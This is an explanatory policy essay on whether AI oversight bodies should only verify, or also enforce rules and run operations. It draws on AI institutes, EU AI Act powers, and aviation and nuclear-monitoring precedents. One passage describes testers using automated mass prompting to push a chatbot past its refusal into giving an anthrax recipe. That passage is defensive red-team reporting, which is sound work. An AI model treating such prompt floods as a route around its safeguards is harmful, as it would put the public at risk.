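# Should AI Verification Bodies Also Enforce Rules or Run Operations?

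## What an AI oversight body can be asked to do

An AI oversight body is an organisation that checks AI developers' claims about their systems, or whether those developers follow the rules that apply to them. Most are very new. Britain and the United States each founded a government institute for testing AI in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten countries besides Britain that now have something similar. The European Union gave the work to a regulator, the AI Office. Non-profit groups and private firms also test AI systems, usually by agreement with the developer.

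These bodies mostly deal with frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Verification is broader and means establishing whether a claim is true or whether someone has kept a rule. Neither definition covers what should happen after the result is known, and the mandates of existing bodies (their formal tasks and powers) differ a great deal on this. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) draws a comparison with car safety. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, analyses the data, shares them with the public and sets national standards. An AI testing institute typically does the equivalent of the crash tests and only some of the other tasks.

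### From observation to consequence

In a hypothetical case, a developer called Larkfield is about to release a model called Wren. A model breaks the rules if it gives usable help in response to 10 or more of 1,000 test requests about making biological weapons. Larkfield announces that Wren passed with a score of 4, but a verifier repeats the test and counts 63. Getting Larkfield to change anything after that count involves several separate tasks, and an oversight body may have the power to do only some of them.

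The verifier needs access to the model before it can count anything. A law or contract may entitle it to that access, or Larkfield may agree to provide it. The finished product shows how Wren treats an ordinary customer, while a copy without its safeguards shows what Wren could do for someone who got around them. Developers frequently give the American institute such copies, according to NIST's May 2026 release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Private evaluators are in a weaker position. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted their work, but the companies can limit the evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations, as the Associated Press points out.

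Measurement comes next. Staff send Wren the 1,000 requests, read the answers and count the harmful ones. The result depends on how hard they try to get harmful answers. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes a team at the British institute asking a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. When the chatbot refused, the team used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a recipe. If Larkfield's verifier had worked that way, it might have counted far more than 63 harmful answers, and Larkfield could fairly have replied that this was a different test. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps on their own, are even harder to measure. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The final booking may be correct even though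 the agent made a huge mistake along the way, and only someone who reads all the steps will notice.

The verifier then reports its findings, which may go to Larkfield alone, to a ministry or to the public, and it has to decide how much of its evidence to show. In a post on the forum LessWrong about outside risk assessment, Buck, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood, uses the term "evidence-laundering" for a report whose conclusion rests on facts that it leaves out. Buck doesn't mean the term as an insult, since the practice lets an assessor draw on a company's secrets without revealing them. But a rival laboratory with access to Wren could repeat the work only if it had details such as the prompts, the version of Wren and the count of 63, and it would have to take the verifier's word if the verifier wrote only that private tests gave cause for concern.

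Up to this point nobody has stated that Larkfield broke the rule. That statement would be a compliance finding, a formal judgement separate from the measurements behind it. Even with a count of 63 against a limit of fewer than 10, someone has to decide two questions that Larkfield's lawyers will argue over: whether a vague answer amounts to "usable help", and whether the rule applies to the bare model or to the product with all its filters on.

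Attribution, or naming who is responsible, needs a different kind of evidence. Suppose Larkfield ran its own test with a filter that blocks dangerous answers, but the version on sale lacks the filter. Larkfield may have removed it to save money, an engineer may have forgotten it, or the cloud company that hosts Wren may have switched it off. The count is 63 in every case, so the verifier would need e-mails, access records and interviews to tell the cases apart. A laboratory that tests models does not normally collect these.

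A verifier that cannot act on its finding can make a referral, passing the finding to a body that can act, such as a regulator, a minister, a court or the council of a treaty organisation. That body may then fine Larkfield, block the release of Wren or withdraw a licence, but it may also bargain, delay or do nothing. A verifier that can impose sanctions itself avoids this uncertainty, but it also gives Larkfield reason to fear it and to take it to court.

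None of this repairs Wren. The developer usually does that. The Indian Express quotes Xander Davies, who leads the British team that attacks models' safeguards, as saying that companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". If the verifier's engineers wrote the missing filter or ran it as a service, the verifier would take on an operational role, meaning practical work beyond checking, and its next test of Wren would partly be a test of its own filter.

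Real cases seldom pass through all these steps in order. In the process Davies describes, measurement leads to a private report and then directly to the developer's repair, without a finding, a culprit or a penalty. Whether that is enough is a current political question in Britain. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the country's safeguards. Several are missing parts of this sequence, including statutory access to models, independent verification of safety claims and a power to stop. The committee wants ministers to decide which risks are acceptable, the existing institute to supply the technical evidence, and a new, separate regulator to enforce the result, according to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

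### Independence, credibility and effectiveness

People who argue about how far along this chain a body should go usually appeal to one of three qualities. Independence is freedom from control by those it inspects, its funders, and governments with a stake in the result. Credibility is how far parties who distrust one another accept the body's findings. Effectiveness is how much the body's work changes what those it inspects do. A body with one of these qualities may lack the others.

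A verifier can be independent without being trusted. If Wren's verifier were a tiny group funded by its own endowment, nobody would control it, but Larkfield, its competitors and foreign governments might all doubt that it had tested the model properly. Buck gives a real case of roughly this kind. The website AI Lab Watch at first rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little about it, and some people at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, found the ratings less credible as a result. Marking developers down for silence gives them a reason to disclose more, but the scores are then no longer the assessor's best guess about the danger. If the assessor gives only its best guess, a developer with bad news can gain by keeping quiet.

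A large government laboratory could be credible and still change nothing. Everyone could respect its work, and Larkfield itself could accept the figure of 63, but Larkfield could still release Wren on the planned date because no one is in a position to stop it. A verifier that Larkfield pays and houses in its own offices could be more effective. It could ask privately on Tuesday for the filter to be restored, and Larkfield could restore it by Friday. But if the same verifier later announced that Wren was safe, a rival government would have little reason to believe it.

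The government institutes face a similar pressure because they depend on developers for access, and an institute on bad terms with developers may have no models to test. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) summarises a comparison of the early institutes by the researchers Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest. The concerns it records include regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees.

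Governments can also compromise independence. In autumn 2026 officials at the American institute were asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics feared that the institute's findings might be altered or muted to please the technology industry. Others expected the arrangement to bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a related report of a plan to transfer three of the institute's senior staff. A White House official said they needed to be closer to where the administration makes its decisions on AI. Both the critics and the supporters could be right, since the institute might gain influence on policy but lose credibility abroad.

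NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the center's official mandate, which includes assessing the AI systems of American adversaries and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A Chinese developer that receives a bad result could cite the second duty as a reason to distrust it, however sound the test.

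### Three existing bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it works through voluntary agreements. AISI reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and in October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It tests models before and after release, tells developers what it finds, publishes research and informs policymakers. It therefore covers the access, measurement and reporting parts of the chain, but its access is precarious. In September 2026 it wrote that no organisation outside the United States had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model. A month later, a minister confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation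 of models, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, shifted towards national security and foreign models in 2025, and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It also relies on voluntary agreements. No statute sets out its duties, and nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally obliged to listen to it, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* observed in July 2026. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May but had stopped publishing them by August. Congress gave it $10 million for 2026, and a loan brings the total to about $15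 million. Transformer put the British institute's staff at more than three times CAISI's, which suggests CAISI has a few dozen people.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and is based on a binding law, the AI Act. *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes regulation as the office's primary mandate, with a safety unit that does work like that of the institutes. The office can request information from developers and impose sanctions itself, without referring the case to another body. Iyer reports that Araujo, Fort and Guest left the office out of their comparison of the first institutes because its mandate was much broader and stronger than those of the institutes.

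An oversight body also needs enough money to carry out its mandate. CAISI lacks the funds to use the powers it already has, even as debate continues over whether to give it more. The US think tank IFP estimated in May 2026 that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan already asked of it in preparing the government for advanced AI. A pared-down version of that work, with basic evaluations and few of the secondary tasks, would need $26 million. The administration requested $27 million for 2027, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a bill to write CAISI into law would provide $20 million a year, although its sponsor thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million.

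Neither government keeps all of its AI security work in one institute. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days with a new model before wider release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the National Security Agency, the electronic intelligence service, as the lead on the scheme's classified benchmarks, while CAISI's mandate refers to unclassified evaluations. Britain has given some operational work to a new National Agentic Security Unit. The October 2026 Budget set aside £40 million for the unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

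### Models, companies and compute

The steps differ depending on what the body inspects. The test of Wren is a check on a model's behaviour. Anyone with the same access can repeat it, and its results can be compared between developers if everybody uses the same test.

In an audit, outsiders examine a company's systems, records and practices against stated criteria. An auditor at Larkfield would spend less time on the 63 than on the 4, asking who ran that test, on which version, who signed it off, and whether anyone inside objected. Buck distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence, and finds it odd that writers on AI auditing so often conflate them. METR, a non-profit evaluator, generates facts when it tests a model for dangerous capabilities, but it analysed facts supplied by Anthropic when it reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Buck suspects that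 companies will supply most of the facts that matter in a serious risk assessment, and that the two jobs require such different skills that one organisation need not do both. If so, a good testing laboratory may be a mediocre auditor. One American proposal would leave audits to licensed private firms, known as independent verification organisations.

Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. Compute inspectors want to know how many chips a site holds, whether the chips are where their owner said, and how much calculation they have done. This information may reveal that Larkfield has secretly trained a second model, which no test of Wren could show, but it reveals almost nothing about whether Wren will explain how to make a pathogen. Checking compute also involves buildings, hardware and electricity, and in that respect it is more like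 inspecting weapons sites than testing software.

### Four positions

There are four main positions on what an oversight body should do with its findings. Under "verify only", the body would establish and report facts, and others would decide on the consequences. Under "verify and enforce", the body could also punish the violations it finds. Under "verify and operate", it would also do practical work, such as repairing safeguards, responding to incidents or running data centres. The fourth position would divide the tasks among linked bodies, each with its own job and a duty to pass on what it finds, much as the Commons committee proposes for Britain.

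## The case for a body that only verifies

People who want an oversight body only to establish and report facts usually want someone else to punish violations. The first AI safety institutes started from this division of labour. When the British government founded its institute, it said the institute was not a regulator. The American and Japanese institutes, the other two in what Araujo, Fort and Guest call the "first wave", also had very little regulatory authority. Iyer lists their functions as research, standards and international cooperation, and suggests that this lack of authority may have kept them relatively free of government bureaucracy. Being part of government still gave them some leverage over companies reluctant to cooperate.

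In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states seldom make a calculated decision to cheat on treaties. More often, they break them because the wording is vague, they lack money or expertise, or they need more time to adjust. The book argues that reporting, checking and discussing the results achieve more than sanctions, which do little about these causes and which governments rarely agree to impose.

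### Telling a verifier about problems

A developer knows things about its own models that an outside test may never find. It has a reason to reveal a problem if it expects outside help to benefit it more than admitting the problem hurts it. A penalty adds to the harm, so the developer keeps some problems to itself, and nobody outside can help with them or warn other developers.

Suppose that Larkfield, the hypothetical developer of Wren, finds ten problems in its model. The benefit of outside help with each problem is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the expected penalty for disclosing a problem is 4 on the same scale. Larkfield discloses the six problems for which help is worth more than 4. If the verifier cannot punish, Larkfield discloses all ten. For any penalty *p* between 0 and 10, the share it discloses is 1 − *p*/10.

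Larkfield hides the four problems it least wants help with. Help would be worth an average of 2 points for each of these and 7 for each of the other six, so the company forgoes only 8 of a possible 50 points, or 16%. The public could lose much more, because its interests differ from Larkfield's. A filter that fails only when somebody asks about pathogens may not drive away any customers, so help with it might be worth 1 point to Larkfield and a great deal to the public.

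The example leaves out any duty to report, which could change the result. Suppose the law requires disclosure and a hidden problem has an even chance of being discovered, in which case Larkfield loses 8. The expected loss from hiding a problem is then 4, the same as from disclosing it, but disclosure also brings help, so Larkfield again discloses everything. If the chance of discovery is only one in four, the expected loss from hiding falls to 2, and Larkfield conceals two problems in ten. An enforcer that is good at discovering hidden problems can therefore learn as much as a verifier without powers.

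The example also holds the number of problems fixed, although the threat of a penalty might lead Larkfield to prevent some of them. Talking to a verifier that can't impose penalties can still hurt Larkfield, because customers may read the verifier's report and a regulator may act on it.

### The aviation reporting system

American aviation has tried both arrangements. On 1 December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood air traffic control, and their airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The pilots told their company, but there was no way to share the information with other airlines, as NASA (2021) recounts.

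The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes aviation rules and punishes people who break them, started a reporting programme in April 1975 that most aviation organisations opposed. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces their distrust to an earlier FAA study of near collisions. People who had supplied data for that study believed the agency had manipulated or left out what they supplied. A writer in a pilots' magazine compared them to citizens reluctant "to work with the cops who might punish them". The FAA had already decided to waive discipline for people who reported, according to Eisenbraun, so a promise from the enforcer was evidently not enough to overcome the distrust.

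The FAA then turned to NASA, which does aviation research and has no power to discipline pilots. NASA would act as an "honest broker", receiving and analysing the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on these terms in April 1976.

A NASA lawyer or pilot first read each report for signs of a crime or an accident. Reports that showed either went to the Justice Department or to accident investigators, with a copy to the FAA, and were the only ones to leave NASA with the reporter's name attached. NASA did not screen for breaches of FAA rules. An analyst telephoned the reporter if something was unclear, then removed everything that could identify them, aiming to finish within 72 hours. The FAA could ask NASA whether anyone had reported a particular incident. If someone had done so in time, the FAA generally waived discipline for everybody involved.

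The number of reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over. NASA received more than 5,000 a year, although the designers had expected 2,000, and 70% contained information about human error. Some reports led to quick changes. Controllers at Las Vegas had twice assigned pilots an altitude of 3,500 feet while directing them towards high ground. One of the pilots learned after repeated questions that the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. NASA alerted the FAA, which changed the procedure. Connell (2016), the programme's director, reported that the total number of reports had passed 1.3 million.

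NASA's involvement doesn't explain the whole increase. The main aviation organisations had also agreed to recommend the new system to their members, and immunity clearly mattered. An FAA scheme for reporting near misses, which ran from 1968 to 1971, lost its immunity provision after about a year. Reports then fell so far that the FAA abandoned the scheme.

Immunity is also useful only to people who might otherwise be punished. A lawyer for the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association described filing a report as a way to take the "punitive aspect" out of an FAA overreaction. So NASA received some of its information because the FAA could punish people. The case is good evidence for keeping the body that collects reports separate from the enforcer, but it is no evidence for abolishing the enforcer.

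The arrangement limited enforcement. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, complained that immunity had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the agency completed 324. He also complained that an airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation. Congressman John Burton replied that 28% of the halted actions had failed because the FAA did not question NASA in time, and that deficiencies in FAA equipment or procedures accounted for another 40%.

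They compromised by keeping reporters anonymous but narrowing the immunity. It now covered only the person who filed the report, and only if that person filed within ten days and had no recent violations. The FAA could finish its investigation and make a compliance finding, but could not penalize someone who qualified. The ten-day limit still applies, and the FAA may not ask NASA for any information that might identify the people involved.

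### A finding from someone with nothing to gain

The second argument is that people have more reason to believe a finding from a body that only verifies. To believe a finding, they need to think the verifier would have reported the opposite if the facts had been different. A body that profits from fines, or has to defend its own earlier decisions, gives them a reason to doubt this. Suppose the verifier that counted 63 harmful answers from Wren had also approved the model for release. An honest count would then be evidence against its approval. A verifier that grants no approvals does not have this conflict, although it may still depend on a funder or a government.

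The US Congress accepted this reasoning for transport accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began work in 1967 as an independent agency within the Department of Transportation. Congress moved it out in 1974 because the department had broad operational and regulatory duties, and an accident might point to the department's own failings.

NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025) covers an accident in January 2024, when a panel that filled an unused exit came off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Investigators found that four bolts had been missing since before Boeing delivered the plane. The board gave the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight in its factory. It also named the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as a contributing cause, a finding that an FAA investigator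 would have had to make about colleagues.

The National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena evidence, but it cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations. Federal law keeps its accident reports out of civil suits for damages. According to the FAA, the recipient of a recommendation has to reply formally and explain what it will or will not do. The board classifies the reply as acceptable or unacceptable and tracks the recommendation until closing it, usually after several years.

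The NTSB does have one role in enforcement. Its judges hear appeals from pilots, mechanics and others against whom the FAA has acted. They received 284 aviation cases in 2025. The board can uphold or overturn the FAA's penalties, but it does not impose penalties itself, so it has none to defend.

Recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations that the NTSB has closed. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives figures between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. These figures are probably running totals, because rates for single years vary more. The board closed 79 recommendations as acceptable and 20 as unacceptable in 2024, a rate of 80%. In 2025 it closed 113 as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, a rate of 90%.

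These rates leave out recommendations that are still open. At the end of 2025, the Department of Transportation's agencies and the Coast Guard had 197 open recommendations with responses the board considered unacceptable. The road safety agency accounted for 62 of these and the FAA for 60. The 82% also reflects more than persuasion. Many recommendations ask a regulator to use its powers, so an airline may make the recommended change because the FAA ordered it to.

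### Inspectors that states will accept

The third argument is that more governments should be willing to accept a body that only verifies. Before accepting international inspectors, a government has to consider how its rivals might use them. If the inspectors can only report, the worst they can do is publish something embarrassing, which the government can dispute. If they can also impose penalties, a hostile majority might use those penalties against it. Wider acceptance matters because inspectors usually learn most about countries that let them in.

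The organisation that monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty follows this design closely. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions and provides for a worldwide network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories, most of which now operate. The stations monitor the ground, oceans and air for shock waves, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. They send their data to Vienna, where analysts work out when and where each event happened and screen out those that look natural. The treaty's protocol leaves the member states, not the analysts, to judge whether the remaining events were nuclear tests. The states all have access to the data and can combine them with their own intelligence.

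North Korea's nuclear tests show how the arrangement works in practice. Seismic stations clearly recorded the May 2009 explosion, but the network detected no radioactive gas that would have confirmed it was nuclear. After the February 2013 test, the network did not detect radioactive xenon consistent with the event until almost eight weeks later, at a station in Japan. By then the UN Security Council had imposed new sanctions. In both cases the organisation supplied measurements, and governments decided what had happened and how to respond.

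The test-ban treaty gives the third argument only partial support. It has 187 signatories but is not in force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first. The United States and China have never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Giving the inspectors modest powers did not overcome these countries' other reasons for staying out. The organisation cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty enters into force. All three countries still host monitoring stations, so they accept monitoring even though they have not accepted a binding ban.

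An AI verifier would find it harder than a nuclear test monitor does to work around a state that does not take part. Seismometers in other countries can detect an underground explosion, but a training run gives off no comparable signal. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors, who have wider mandates, also need access to sites.

### The September 2026 call

A group of governments now wants an international AI body with similar tasks. On 21 September 2026, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories are leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission.

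They first ask companies for transparent safety protocols, mandatory testing before release, and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to trusted evaluation. Finally, they ask UN member states to explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when models cross capability thresholds.

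The proposed institution would write standards as well as verify. This slightly weakens the second argument, because a body may be slow to report that its own standard works badly. However, the signatories propose consequences as limited as those in the test-ban treaty. They mention no fines, licences or power to stop a release. When a model crosses a threshold, the institution would call governments together to decide what to do.

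The signatories also do not define the thresholds or give anyone a right to inspect a developer, and "enable verification" could mean anything from sending in inspectors to publishing a test method. They call testing mandatory but do not say who would require it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the appeal is not binding and creates no UN agency, and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, as Anews reports, but that agency's inspectors work under binding agreements.

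UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the appeal and returned to the subject on 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados. He wanted an international framework for managing AI risks with credible, independent oversight, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Countries would also share lessons from serious incidents and make their assessments comparable. Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* gives a one-year deadline and lists shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight as a possible starting point. The formal request from the summit was milder, asking member states to "begin discussions", as quoted in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will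 have to pursue the framework.

The UN already has a 40-member scientific panel on AI. Guterres called it an "early warning system and evidence engine" in *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*, but none of the tasks described there involves inspecting developers. The new institution would have to add inspections.

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, told the Barbados summit that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call, a separate declaration on AI security, to get access to markets. Losing a market would be a heavy penalty, and governments could impose it themselves while a verifier only supplied the facts.

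### When nobody acts on a recommendation

The obvious objection is that people can ignore a body that only recommends, and the NTSB's record contains bad examples. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. A year later the board issued 50 recommendations. In July 2026 its chairwoman wrote that the country was "no closer today" to addressing many of the serious safety gaps behind the crash (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy*). The record on railways is worse. By one journalism centre's count, the federal rail regulator had acted on just five of 81 NTSB recommendations (*Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations*, 2026).

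Defenders of a narrow mandate can reply that a recommendation may reach someone with the power to act on it. In March 2025, long before the Washington investigation ended, the board issued two urgent recommendations about helicopter routes near the airport. By its account, the transport secretary acted on them immediately. Congress took up many of the later ones. The Senate passed a bill in December 2025 and the House passed a different one in April 2026, according to Aero Corner's *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes* (2026), but the two chambers had not agreed on a final version when Homendy wrote. The delay came from elected politicians who disagreed about the remedy. An investigator with the power to impose its own remedy would have avoided the delay by taking that decision away from them.

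Investigators also get changes made without a formal recommendation. NTSB's *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024) describes how they told Boston's transit authority that a speed warning sign stood 286 feet before a slow section of track, when the authority's own standard required 350. Five days later, the authority reported that it had moved the sign. The board recorded 193 such safety actions in 2024 and 356 in 2025, though that includes some that organisations took independently of an investigation. The aviation reporting system worked in a similar way. *NASA aviation safety reporting system* records that in the system's first quarter NASA sent out 130 alert bulletins about possible hazards and received responses to 108.

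These replies work best for problems that the recipient wants to fix. Moving a sign is cheap, and pilots and airlines both want to avoid flying into mountains. A developer that would lose months of sales by delaying a model has much more reason to refuse. The aviation bodies also worked alongside the FAA, which could enforce rules. The NTSB has a legal right to evidence and can expect a formal answer to its recommendations, while the British and American AI institutes can't count on either.

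## The case for letting the verifier enforce

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation that studies data and AI, has argued since 2024 that voluntary testing is not enough. Its *Safety first?* concluded that the British government's testing institute was failing to provide assurance that AI systems are safe, and called for statutory powers to replace the voluntary approach. In August 2025 it proposed five tests for a British AI bill, including what powers regulators would have to intervene. It wanted AI brought into line with sectors such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). By July 2026 it was asking for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when harms appear. Its concern was that nobody had to act on the test results,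 and MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) quotes no complaint about the testers' skill.

A similar idea came up in Canada before the country had an AI safety institute. *What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like?*, a 2024 Schwartz Reisman Institute post by Sarah Rosa, a law student and research assistant there, suggested exploring powers for the new body to compel companies to hand over models and to block the release of any model that failed safety standards. Rosa noted that Canada lacked the legislation for either power. The bill that might have supplied it died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

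Other critics of powerless institutes don't ask for a single body that both verifies and enforces. Sridhar (2024), in *AI Safety Institutes Crop Up Around the World*, argued that non-binding standards amount to self-regulation because companies decide which ones suit them, but thought institutes could usefully supplement agencies with enforcement powers. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, wrote that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight, but proposed a network of independent research laboratories that would also have no power to punish. It is fairly easy to argue that somebody should be able to act on a bad result, but giving that power to the verifier itself needs a further argument.

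### Access, release and fines

Proposals for "statutory powers" often treat three different powers as one. The first is the power to compel access, which would let a verifier test Wren, the hypothetical model, even if its developer Larkfield refused. Compelling access punishes nobody, and a body that only verifies can have this power, as American accident investigators do. But the power needs to be backed by a penalty for refusal. If the verifier has to ask another agency to impose that penalty, Larkfield can refuse, release Wren and wait to see whether the other agency acts.

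A power to block a release works before the harm happens, so mistakes in either direction are serious. Larkfield loses months of sales if the verifier wrongly stops Wren, and the public suffers the harm if it wrongly lets Wren through. The effect of the power also depends heavily on what happens when the verifier does nothing. Suppose developers finish 50 models in a year and the verifier has the staff to test ten. The other 40 wait if every release needs prior approval, as Rosa suggests, but go on sale untested if the verifier can only stop releases it objects to.

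A fine comes after the violation, and it leaves Wren on the market unless someone also orders a change. It is useful mainly as a deterrent, when Larkfield is deciding whether breaking the rule is worth the risk.

### When breaking the rule pays

A company that cares only about money will follow a rule if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from breaking it. The expected penalty is the chance of detection, times the chance that someone acts on the finding, times the size of the fine.

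Suppose Larkfield would gain €20 million by releasing Wren without its filter. The verifier has a 50% chance of noticing, and the fine is €300 million. If every finding leads to a fine, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 1 × 300, or €150 million, so Larkfield keeps the filter. Now suppose the verifier has to refer its findings to a separate enforcer that acts on one in ten. The expected penalty falls to 0.5 × 0.1 × 300, or €15 million. Larkfield now gains an average of €5 million by breaking the rule, even though the chance of detection and the size of the fine haven't changed.

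This is the strongest argument against a handover between bodies. The second body may have other priorities or too few staff, or its minister may not want a quarrel with the company. One in ten is a plausible figure. The American rail regulator acted on an even smaller share of the accident investigators' recommendations, although a recommendation is not a finding that someone broke a rule.

With the same figures, the handover undermines deterrence only if the enforcer acts on two findings in fifteen or fewer. An enforcer that acted on a fifth of them would still deter Larkfield. The required rate rises with the gain. If Larkfield stood to make €100 million, the enforcer would have to act on more than two findings in three, and above €150 million even acting on every finding would not deter it.

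The chance of detection may also fall when the verifier can punish, because developers disclose less, as in the earlier example of Larkfield's ten problems. On the original figures, if action is certain, detection could drop from 50% to about 7% before developers stood to gain from breaking the rule. But deterrence only protects the public from what the rules already forbid, and a verifier that hears less from developers will be slower to learn about other dangers.

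Finally, the calculation assumes that a body with the power to verify and enforce always uses both. Combining the powers removes the handover, but the body may still be reluctant to act. The European Union now offers a test of this.

### How the EU AI Office can act

The European Commission gained enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if these do not settle its concerns.

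The European Commission's formal powers begin with a request for information. *Article 91* of the AI Act lets the Commission demand the documents that the act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. The request must state its legal basis and a deadline, and warn the developer about fines for wrong or misleading answers.

If the answers are insufficient, the office can test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets the office evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the act's scientific panel of independent experts. The office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states.

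*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets out how much access the European Commission can get to a model. The access covers the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code and the computers that host it. Evaluators may get every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also have the developer switch off logs that would reveal what they tested. On paper, these powers go well beyond what the British and American institutes can insist on.

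The Commission can have outside experts do the evaluation. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI developer, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object to an expert in writing but has no veto.

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act also lets the European Commission request three kinds of measure from a developer: steps to comply with the act, measures to reduce a risk, and restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can fine a developer that does not comply with a request. A developer can also offer its own remedy during a formal dialogue, and the Commission can then make it binding and close the matter.

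*Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the developer intentionally or negligently breached the act, gave a misleading answer, refused access or failed to carry out a requested measure. The same institution can therefore demand access and punish a refusal, which closes the gap that Larkfield could exploit.

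Larkfield's €300 million fine would be the maximum for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million. If such a company has an even chance of escaping detection, its expected fine is at most €7.5 million, which will not deter it from a violation worth €20 million. Taking its model off the market would be a much more serious threat, because the company would lose the gain.

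The Commission can act quickly in urgent cases. It can order interim measures before it opens proceedings if it finds, on a first look, that the developer has broken the act. The July rules specifically mention keeping a model off the market as one such measure.

### The first four months

The office sent its first formal requests in August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set dealt with security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed out of the informal dialogues. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

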